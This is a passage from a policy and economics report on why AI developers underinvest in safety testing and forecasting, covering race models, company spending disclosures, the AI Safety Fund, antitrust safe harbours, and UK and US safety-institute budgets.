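The first term is Nr because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger it adds. In the second term, κ measures how strongly the odds of winning depend on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required cut is 0.75 percent + 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. That is 33 times the cut that justifies a month's delay under a common rule.

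| Arrangement | Computing power used to advance capabilities | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would devote half their computing power to advancing capabilities. Gan acknowledges that this choice largely determines how much of the 8.3 percent comes from the prize.

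The effect attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent. When the racing labs start from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the figures are 69 and 20 percent. The more robust finding is that the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every private advantage of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger.

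Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one company setting an example. If one of the three labs adopts the very slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. If one of the three labs slows down by a smaller amount, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that.

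Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The voluntary accord provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee, but it doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. In the model, even raising safety work from 5 to 25 percent of every lab's computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by speeding up development.

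### Customers who pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* focuses on customers, whom Gan leaves out of the labs' payoffs. In its model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, while the provider loses nothing directly.

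The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training, then bargains with each business over a fee. Each business can add safety training of its own before they all compete for consumers. The fees let the provider collect part of what its safety work is worth to the businesses.

For example, suppose one more dollar of the provider's safety work saves each business 30 cents, and the provider captures half the savings. With three businesses, the work saves 90 cents and is not worth doing. With five, it saves $1.50, but the provider would collect only 75 cents, so it does not do the work. With ten, the provider collects $1.50 and does the work. The five businesses face a collective-action problem because they would gain by paying the provider more for safety, but bargaining separately over fees does not lead them to do so.

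The businesses spend less on safety when the provider supplies more of it, much as private contributions fall when a government grant arrives. Each business has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider doesn't supply. If the target is 100 units and the provider goes from supplying 40 to supplying 70, the business cuts its own addition from 60 to 30, and the chatbot is no safer. The chatbot becomes safer only if the provider supplies more than 100 units.

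More competition among the businesses can therefore raise or lower safety. Each new customer brings the provider more fees, so it tends to invest more. But a more crowded market also reduces each business's profit, which lowers its safety target. Overall safety falls with each new business while the businesses are still topping up what the provider supplies, but rises once the provider supplies more than the target. As the businesses' products become more alike, the target first falls and then rises.

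Competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. This is the opposite of the race models, in which a business that takes more care loses sales to rivals. The provider may still invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit.

A minimum safety standard for the finished product has no effect if it is below the businesses' own target. If it is higher, the businesses invest more in safety, and the provider invests at least as much as before. If the standard applies to the provider's model instead, the businesses may spend less on safety, but never so much less that the product becomes less safe. Either standard can be so strict that businesses stop using the model or the provider leaves the market. The analysis assumes perfect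 enforcement.

In this economic model, adding more providers lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, provided that customers find it costly to switch. It assumes that no provider gains from being first. It also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only errors that more training data can reduce, so it gives little reason to expect a provider to look for ways its AI could help someone attack a power grid.

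### Reputation and the sale of assurance

Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. If buyers cannot tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, they will pay the same for both, and the careful developer will earn no return on its extra testing. A developer may therefore pay for an evaluation to give buyers evidence that its model is safe. Such assurance is easier to sell than most anticipatory work because a favourable report on one developer's model helps that developer's sales and does little for its rivals.

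Reputation can also punish a careless developer, as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) shows in a model of a race between two teams. The teams divide the market in each round in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores precautions may be caught, and then it earns nothing from the market. If carelessness doubles a team's speed, the team gets two-thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, disasters and the final prize, a careless team earns more on average in that round only if its chance of being caught is below 25 percent.

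That chance depends on someone checking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have stronger reasons to follow good practice when they publicly disclose their safety measures and risk assessments and others verify them, because departures would be apparent. It favours evaluators with no commercial or contractual ties to the developers. But it notes that such evaluators need access to the models and the developers' permission, so a company that fears exposure can refuse both.

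In the worked example, reputation can reverse the effect of rivalry. If each dollar a developer spends on visible testing wins it 50 cents of business from the others, the developers keep spending until 8/G falls to 0.5, which happens at a total of $16 million. If each dollar wins 80 cents of business, they spend $40 million in total, as much as they would under an agreement. With a larger reward, they would spend more than that.

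But customers reward only the testing they can see and care about, so a company that sells assurance still has reason to favour the flattering tests Esposito and Zhang describe. It also has little reason to pay for forecasts of dangers its customers have not yet thought about.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Who bears the harm | What being first is worth | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
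| Armstrong and colleagues | All the teams | The difference between success and a rival's success, which depends on enmity | More danger in most cases |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm, in or out of the race | An enormous prize | More speed and more danger |
| Gan | All the labs | Better odds of a prize worth half the industry's final value | More danger in the calibrated cases |
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | The businesses that use the model | Nothing | More investment by the provider, but overall safety can fall or rise |

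Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who bears the harm. If a business customer has to pay for an accident, it will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a financial reason to make one. If a catastrophe hurts everyone, no single buyer will pay the full value of preventing it. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the risk falls only on the developer that ignores precautions. That developer has good reason to weigh the danger to itself, but this would not protect outsiders if they were also exposed.

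The provider in the supply-chain model can charge for safety because the businesses know how much of it they are buying. If they had to guess, the fee would depend on their guess, and the provider would gain little by investing more in safety. The case for market incentives therefore depends on evaluation work that the market may fail to supply.

The value of being first is probably the hardest assumption to check. Gan assumes that a lab with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time. A lead may be worth less if customers can easily switch to whichever model is currently best, or far more if an early lead in automating research keeps growing.

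Each model may be correct for a different kind of harm. Competition is likely to encourage companies to invest in preventing frequent, visible failures that hurt paying customers, and to discourage them from investing in preventing rare disasters that would hurt everyone. A company could therefore run plenty of tests for bad advice and too few for dangerous abilities.

### Information about risk and measures against it

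Most of these models concern mitigation. Safety directly lowers the chance of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and it consists of extra training in the supply-chain model. Safety research in Gan's model produces knowledge, but the labs already know how their choices affect the danger. Nobody in these three models pays to find out how dangerous a system is, so their conclusions apply only partly to anticipatory work.

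Free-riding is likely to be a bigger problem for published tests, which any rival can use, than for training that makes only one developer's model safer. But where a catastrophe at one company would ruin them all, a developer benefits when its rivals use its tests, so it has a reason to give the tests away as long as they do not help competitors move faster. In the supply-chain model, by contrast, a business that helped its rivals become safer would lose sales to them.

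*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recognises that some research on assessing dangerous capabilities could be shared, listing it as an "area of mutual interest", but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

Some race models examine what happens when developers learn how capable their competitors are. In the two-team example, where μ and e are both 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability and a 67 percent chance when everyone knows every team's capability. A leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. This matters for evaluation because published test results show companies how close their rivals are.

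Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safe level of capability rises steadily. If either firm exceeds that level, both face a risk of disaster that grows with the excess. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low but cannot do so when it is high. Holding back becomes harder for both if they can hide their latest capabilities until release. The conclusions probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, whereas these firms can watch each other and react. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower the risk of disaster, so publishing capability results does not always reduce it.

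The work closest to the problem of funding information is *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), which makes its argument without a formal model. It examines the documents in which developers describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. These policies concentrate on prevention within one company and contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha argues that preparing for this joint response is a public good whose benefits are spread widely and whose costs fall on whoever slows down, limits a release or keeps staff on standby.

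Competition adds obstacles to defining and monitoring warning signs. Companies resist writing down exactly which signs would make them act, because vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and respond to rivals. Choosing good signs also takes a lot of work. Poorly chosen ones can cause false alarms, which damage a company's credibility, or miss real problems, which lets harm build up. The data must then be collected and analysed continually. Without steady funding, monitoring is reduced to occasional checks that give no early warning, which makes it look even less worth funding. Much of this work is forecasting and horizon scanning, so Mengesha's argument applies to these obstacles more directly than the race models do.

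Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would publish scenarios and collect plans from developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Organisations with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond. Access to the detailed plans could be restricted to those who need them.

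The registry would help companies see whether others intended to act, which could reduce their fear of being the only one to slow down, but they would still have a commercial incentive to go faster. Mengesha also acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans that they can't carry out and don't intend to, and that regulated companies might try to narrow the list of scenarios. The proposal still needs a public authority to run it and independent experts to review the plans, and because the companies are competing, none of them has much reason to pay for either.

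## Company accounts: what AI developers spend and what they share

If the theory is right, developers spend too little on anticipatory work and share too little of what they find. Their accounts provide little evidence either way, because they contain many figures on computing power but almost none on testing. No frontier developer has published a total for its spending on evaluation, forecasting, incident tracking or horizon scanning.

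### Anthropic's prospectus

The most useful financial record is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute, the computing power that trains and runs its models. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this money went to research and development.

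Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the same filing that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the compute bill in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more in that half-year, about $6.5 billion, paid for research, model development, the company's own use of Claude, and free users. That sum includes any compute Anthropic used for safety, but the filing doesn't list it separately.

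Anthropic tells investors that its compute is "a single, fungible pool", which it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and to test a model for knowledge of bioweapons the next, and it has had no business reason to record the two uses separately.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report three things, including how they divide their compute. The company estimated that from 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute and AI-led research took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan points out that the 6 percent figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

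Six percent of $6.5 billion is about $390 million for half a year, which is only a rough guide to Anthropic's spending on safety compute. The true figure would be lower if free users and internal use took up much of the $6.5 billion, and it could be higher or lower if that week in July was unusual. The estimate also combines testing with mitigation.

Compute is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Forecasting and horizon scanning need hardly any compute and mostly take people's time, so a company could double its spending on both without changing the 6 percent.

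When a company delays a release for safety, it loses revenue that it would have earned, and its accounts don't record that loss as spending. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If so, the filing may understate what the company gives up.

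### Why safety has no line in the accounts

Other developers' finances are harder to see. The research group Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies with enough public data: Anthropic and the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai. It divides spending into research compute, other compute, staff, and everything else, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, it could not separate staff costs from the rest. Compute was the largest expense at all three companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but OpenAI has not said how much of that is for testing.

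System cards, which developers publish with new models, describe the tests a company ran and their results, but do not normally give the cost. A count of safety staff would help a little in estimating how much a company spends on finding weaknesses, but job titles are an unreliable guide when the same people also repair them.

Many tests also serve two purposes. A company that measures how well its model breaks into a simulated network learns both how dangerous the model is and how well it writes code and carries out long tasks, which customers pay for. The company could fairly book the cost as safety or as product development. It might choose safety to look careful, or product development to look lean to investors.

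Gan mainly asks where the compute should come from if a company decides to do more safety research. Taking it from customers keeps new abilities on schedule but gives customers less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. In the illustrative scenario that Gan also uses to model racing labs, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 15 percent by taking it from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, and doing more of the work early lowers it to 51 percent.

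In the model, when research already takes more than about 64 percent of a company's compute, taking compute from capability research harms customers less than rationing them further. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 appear to put it above that threshold, but they do not settle the matter because the 73 percent figure includes free users and internal use. The model also treats safety research as a single activity, so a company cannot use it to decide how much to spend on testing.

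### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, over four years. The pledge mainly concerned mitigation rather than anticipating risks, but it was unusually specific.

Jan Leike, who led the work, resigned in May 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes his complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year into its planned four years. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and had never given it close to the promised 20 percent of compute.

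Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, safety's share of its compute would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge covered 20 percent of a fixed 2023 stock. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its stock of compute grew at the same rate, the pledged amount would be less than 1 percent of the total after three years. If OpenAI had instead promised a share of each year's compute, the amount for safety would have grown with the company, but outsiders would still have needed accounts to check that it kept the promise.

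### The AI Safety Fund

Developers have also pooled some money to pay for independent research. In late 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund, which raised just over $10 million. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the four companies shared the cost with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum does not say how much each funder gave, so the companies' share of the total is unknown.

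More than 100 teams applied in the round that the announcement describes, but only 11 received funding. They shared just over $5 million, or nearly half a million dollars each on average. Judging by the projects' titles, about seven are evaluation work. For example, SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois is testing the hacking abilities of agents that can operate a computer. The rest concern monitoring, detection and oversight. None of the 11 is a forecasting project, an incident database or a horizon scan.

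The fund appears to be running down. The Meridian Institute, which originally managed it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to research. Not much can be left, because this round took about half of the money and earlier grantees had already received some. The announcement mentions no new contributions.

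In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest data-centre companies' expected AI investment for the year at nearly $700 billion, about 70,000 times what the fund has raised since it began. Epoch AI describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone expects to spend more than $895 billion over the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and about half of it before the end of 2030.

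These ratios are startling but not very informative, since researchers can write a good test without their own data centres. The rough estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, $390 million for six months, is a better comparison. If it is right, one company used nearly 40 times as much on its own safety work as four companies and their philanthropic partners have put into the common fund since 2023. The theory predicts such a gap, because a developer captures more of the value of work on its own models than of shared work. The gap does not prove free-riding, though, because a company can still publish its in-house research for everyone.

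### Who contributes

Three public lists give some idea of who takes part in shared work: the fund's donors, the Forum's members, and the companies with which METR says it has piloted risk assessments. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the Forum's 2025 members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models.

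| Developer | Credited as a donor to the AI Safety Fund | Member of the Forum | Worked with METR on risk assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Amazon, Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | Not listed |

The same three companies appear on every list, and several large developers appear on none. But the lists record only participation, so a member of the Forum may do very little, while a company outside it may test thoroughly and keep the results to itself. Developers that release their weights, as Moonshot does, also let anyone examine their models without asking. This contributes to openness, but it leaves others to pay for the examination, as the British and American governments did with Kimi K3.

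Free-riding is harder to observe than sharing, because outsiders can count the tests and threat reports a company publishes but can't see its use of other developers' work.

In March 2025, the Forum announced an agreement under which its members exchange safety information. Felstead found very few public details of how it works. If it works well, six companies learn from one another's near-misses, but their competitors, incident researchers and the public do not.

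Anthropic's September figures show how much of this information a developer holds. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or some 20,000. Each week, another system picks out about 100,000 records of finished work for closer inspection, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person. No outside database could track incidents on this scale. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the rates and its methods, which it hopes other developers will copy. Another company cannot learn from the rates alone what went wrong or how to prevent it.

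Audits give a closer view, but only of companies that agree to them. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how far AI could speed up its research. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the way its questions were framed and divided up, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

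These corrections are useful, and Anthropic deserves some credit for making them possible. But voluntary openness has a drawback. Because Anthropic admitted a reviewer, it now has a public list of its mistakes, which companies that admit nobody don't have. Customers or investors who don't understand this may think the more open company is more careless.

### Secrecy and security

Free-riding may explain why developers share little, but they may also want to protect commercial secrets, keep dangerous details from attackers, or avoid violating antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors. Each of these three other reasons fits some of what they withhold.

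The best direct evidence is for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and on interviews with its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers".

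That reason is hard to assess from outside. Anthropic loses business if it publishes information that speeds up a rival, and in the race models this also increases the danger to everyone. A selfish company and a public-spirited one might therefore delete the same paragraphs. METR negotiated the right to disclose that the company had deleted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than they would learn from a report the company wrote itself.

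Security is a good reason to withhold working attacks, unrepaired weaknesses and some test questions, but a poor reason to withhold budgets. Attackers could not use figures on how many people a developer employs on evaluation, or what share of its research money they spend. Competitors might learn a little about the developer's priorities, but hardly enough to copy a model. Spending figures are probably missing because nobody has required companies to keep such accounts, and keeping them takes work.

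### Antitrust law and the proposed safe harbours

The legal worry comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up markets, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

Joint testing and the exchange of incident reports would usually fall under the rule of reason. A joint pause is legally riskier. Under such an agreement, if one developer found a dangerous ability, all would stop developing that type of model until they had a remedy. Felstead thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available, but an agreement among competitors to hold back a product looks like a classic restriction of output. OpenAI's charter raises a similar question by promising that the company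 will stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting would probably require an agreement with the other project.

Even companies that would win an antitrust case may avoid cooperating on safety rather than risk one. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of cooperation on safety the law allows. That December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been one of the few official sources of reassurance.

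Felstead proposes several remedies, most of which build on existing law:

- Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review.
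- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, and apply the same rule to the risks of frontier models.
- The two agencies could bring back their guidelines, with explicit "safe harbours" for safety research. This would be quicker than legislation.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out, though this would take more effort for each project.

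Antitrust law only partly explains why companies share so little. Section 1 concerns agreements, so it does not stop a company from publishing its own tests, incidents or budget. It also did not prevent four competitors from setting up a common fund. The Forum's members made their information-sharing agreement three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, when the legal position was less clear than before. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025.

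That joint exercise covered only models already on sale. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, but commercial secrecy would have produced the same limit, because an unreleased model is what a company would least like a competitor to examine. Clearer law would show which explanation is right, because if developers had a safe harbour and still kept their unreleased models from one another, we would know that fear of regulators had not been the main obstacle.

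A safe harbour would be useful for joint tests and especially for pauses, but it would not make anyone pay for them. In the worked example, each of the five developers was free to cooperate but still had a reason to let the other four pay.

### The limits of voluntary disclosure

Companies can disclose only the risks they have thought to examine. When Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, it had not considered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this omission. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". In April, an outside tip led it to discover that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models, including one of its most capable.

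Anthropic corrected the record publicly, as it should have. But for months the company did not know that its original report was incomplete, and readers had no way to tell. More disclosure of the same kind would not have helped, because someone needed to examine what the company had not.

Missing test results for a given danger are even harder to interpret, because the developer may have skipped the test, run it and found nothing, or found something alarming. Comparing companies is also difficult. If a second developer announced that 10 percent of its research compute went to safety, nobody could tell whether it was more careful than Anthropic or had used a broader definition of safety. Anthropic describes compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, but outsiders can most easily verify the total, and the dispute would be about how much of it counts as safety research.

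Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could check the labels, report incidents and notice missing tests. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. Evaluators still need the company's invitation, and unless a law requires disclosure, the developers the public knows least about can keep declining to invite them.

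## Government budgets: what states pay for AI safety institutes

Governments can set up their own testing bodies without a developer's invitation. They normally publish what they plan to spend, so their budgets are easier to read than company accounts. These budgets are small, and the largest, for Britain's AISI, is about $80 million a year. That is roughly a tenth of Anthropic's yearly spending on computing power for safety, going by the earlier rough estimate.

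### Britain's flat £60 million

The British science department, DSIT, allocated AISI £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year, about half a percent of its £13.9 billion research budget (DSIT, 2025). In October 2025, DSIT published plans to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a total of £240 million. According to a footnote, the money is to "maintain current operations".

Economists call this a flat cash settlement. The budget stays the same in pounds while prices rise, so it buys less each year. The table shows what AISI's budget would be worth in 2025/26 prices at two illustrative inflation rates.

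| Financial year | Planned budget (£ million) | Value with 2% inflation | Value with 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 |

By the last year, AISI's budget would buy 16 to 19 percent less than in 2025/26. To keep up with inflation of 2 percent, AISI would need about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than the plan provides. Its costs will probably rise faster than general inflation, because it competes with AI companies for staff. If its salaries rise by 3 percent a year, a fixed payroll budget that covers 200 people in 2026/27 will cover 183 three years later.

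AISI is the only body in DSIT's table whose budget is the same in all four years. The department's total research budget will grow faster than inflation, and the planned budget of ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, rises from £220 million to £400 million. But DSIT calls the figures a guide and has given itself more freedom to move money between programmes, so AISI could get more or less than £60 million.

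The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a single line in the tables, which don't show how it divides the money between staff, tests and grants. It lists its main activities as testing leading systems before release, advising British and allied officials, and research, including more than £15 million in grants. One scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects on subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems.

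A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. It has more than £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most alignment research counts as mitigation, so AISI's budget overstates what Britain spends on anticipating risks. The £27 million also includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and a contribution from Microsoft, so not all of it is public money.

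OpenAI's gift fits Andreoni's warm-glow account better than complete crowding out, since a ministerial announcement is good publicity. The gift supplies about a fifth of the money in one of AISI's main grant programmes, and AISI tests OpenAI's models. The conflict of interest is mild because the money goes to outside researchers and does not pay for those tests, but AISI still has a reason to avoid losing the funding.

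### America's $10 million, and the difference between authorising and appropriating

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI and up to $10 million on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. CAISI therefore had no guaranteed minimum. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts CAISI's budget at $11 million. That year, Congress also gave NIST $663 million for projects that individual members had requested.

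Most of the larger figures for the centre reported in the press are for money that Congress has not provided. They come from authorisations, which are laws that set up or continue a programme and often name a sum that Congress may later give it. An agency can spend that money only after Congress passes another kind of law, called an appropriation.

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the federal AI security centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The committee approved the bill unanimously. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how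 many technical experts the centre could hire. In both cases he acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right number. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the question of money to endanger the bill.

The Trump administration had already asked for more than the bill would authorise. According to Gates and Szakal, its fiscal 2027 budget request would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's overall funding by 28 percent, not counting projects requested by members of Congress. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, gives $27 million, apparently because it leaves out about $1 million of routine adjustments. The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST.

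The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobbied for an increase, writing to Congress in April with more than 20 other organisations, including a software industry association and the software company Workday (ARI, 2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support too. Companies may sincerely want a competent public tester, but they also have a financial reason to ask for one, because taxpayers would pay for tests that the companies can use.

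None of this has produced new money so far. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the relevant spending bill by 32 to 28 in May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate committee finished releasing its own drafts only on 16 November (National Association of Counties, *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills*, 2026). Fiscal 2027 began in October without a full-year budget. A stopgap law lets agencies keep spending at roughly the previous year's rate until 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026).

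*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that another stopgap is the most likely outcome. The administration has suggested one until 31 March, while some Democrats want it to end in February. If it runs to the end of March at last year's rate, the centre will have received about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year. Even if Congress then granted the full request, the centre would have only six months to recruit for the new posts and spend most of the increase. If Congress passes nothing by 11 December, funding will lapse for the third time in 2026. Mengesha warns that monitoring shrinks to occasional checks without steady funding, which applies to public bodies as well as to companies.

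### How CAISSI stopped publishing

The centre's budget has changed little in the past year, but almost everything else about it has. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (The House bill would have given it yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.)

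ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. It had published the Kimi K3 assessment with AISI that same summer.

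The end of publication is awkward because the pending budget request includes money for it. About $5 million of the proposed increase is for research and for "publishing of evaluations of frontier models", according to the House Science Committee's briefing.

The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises an October report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's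 staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

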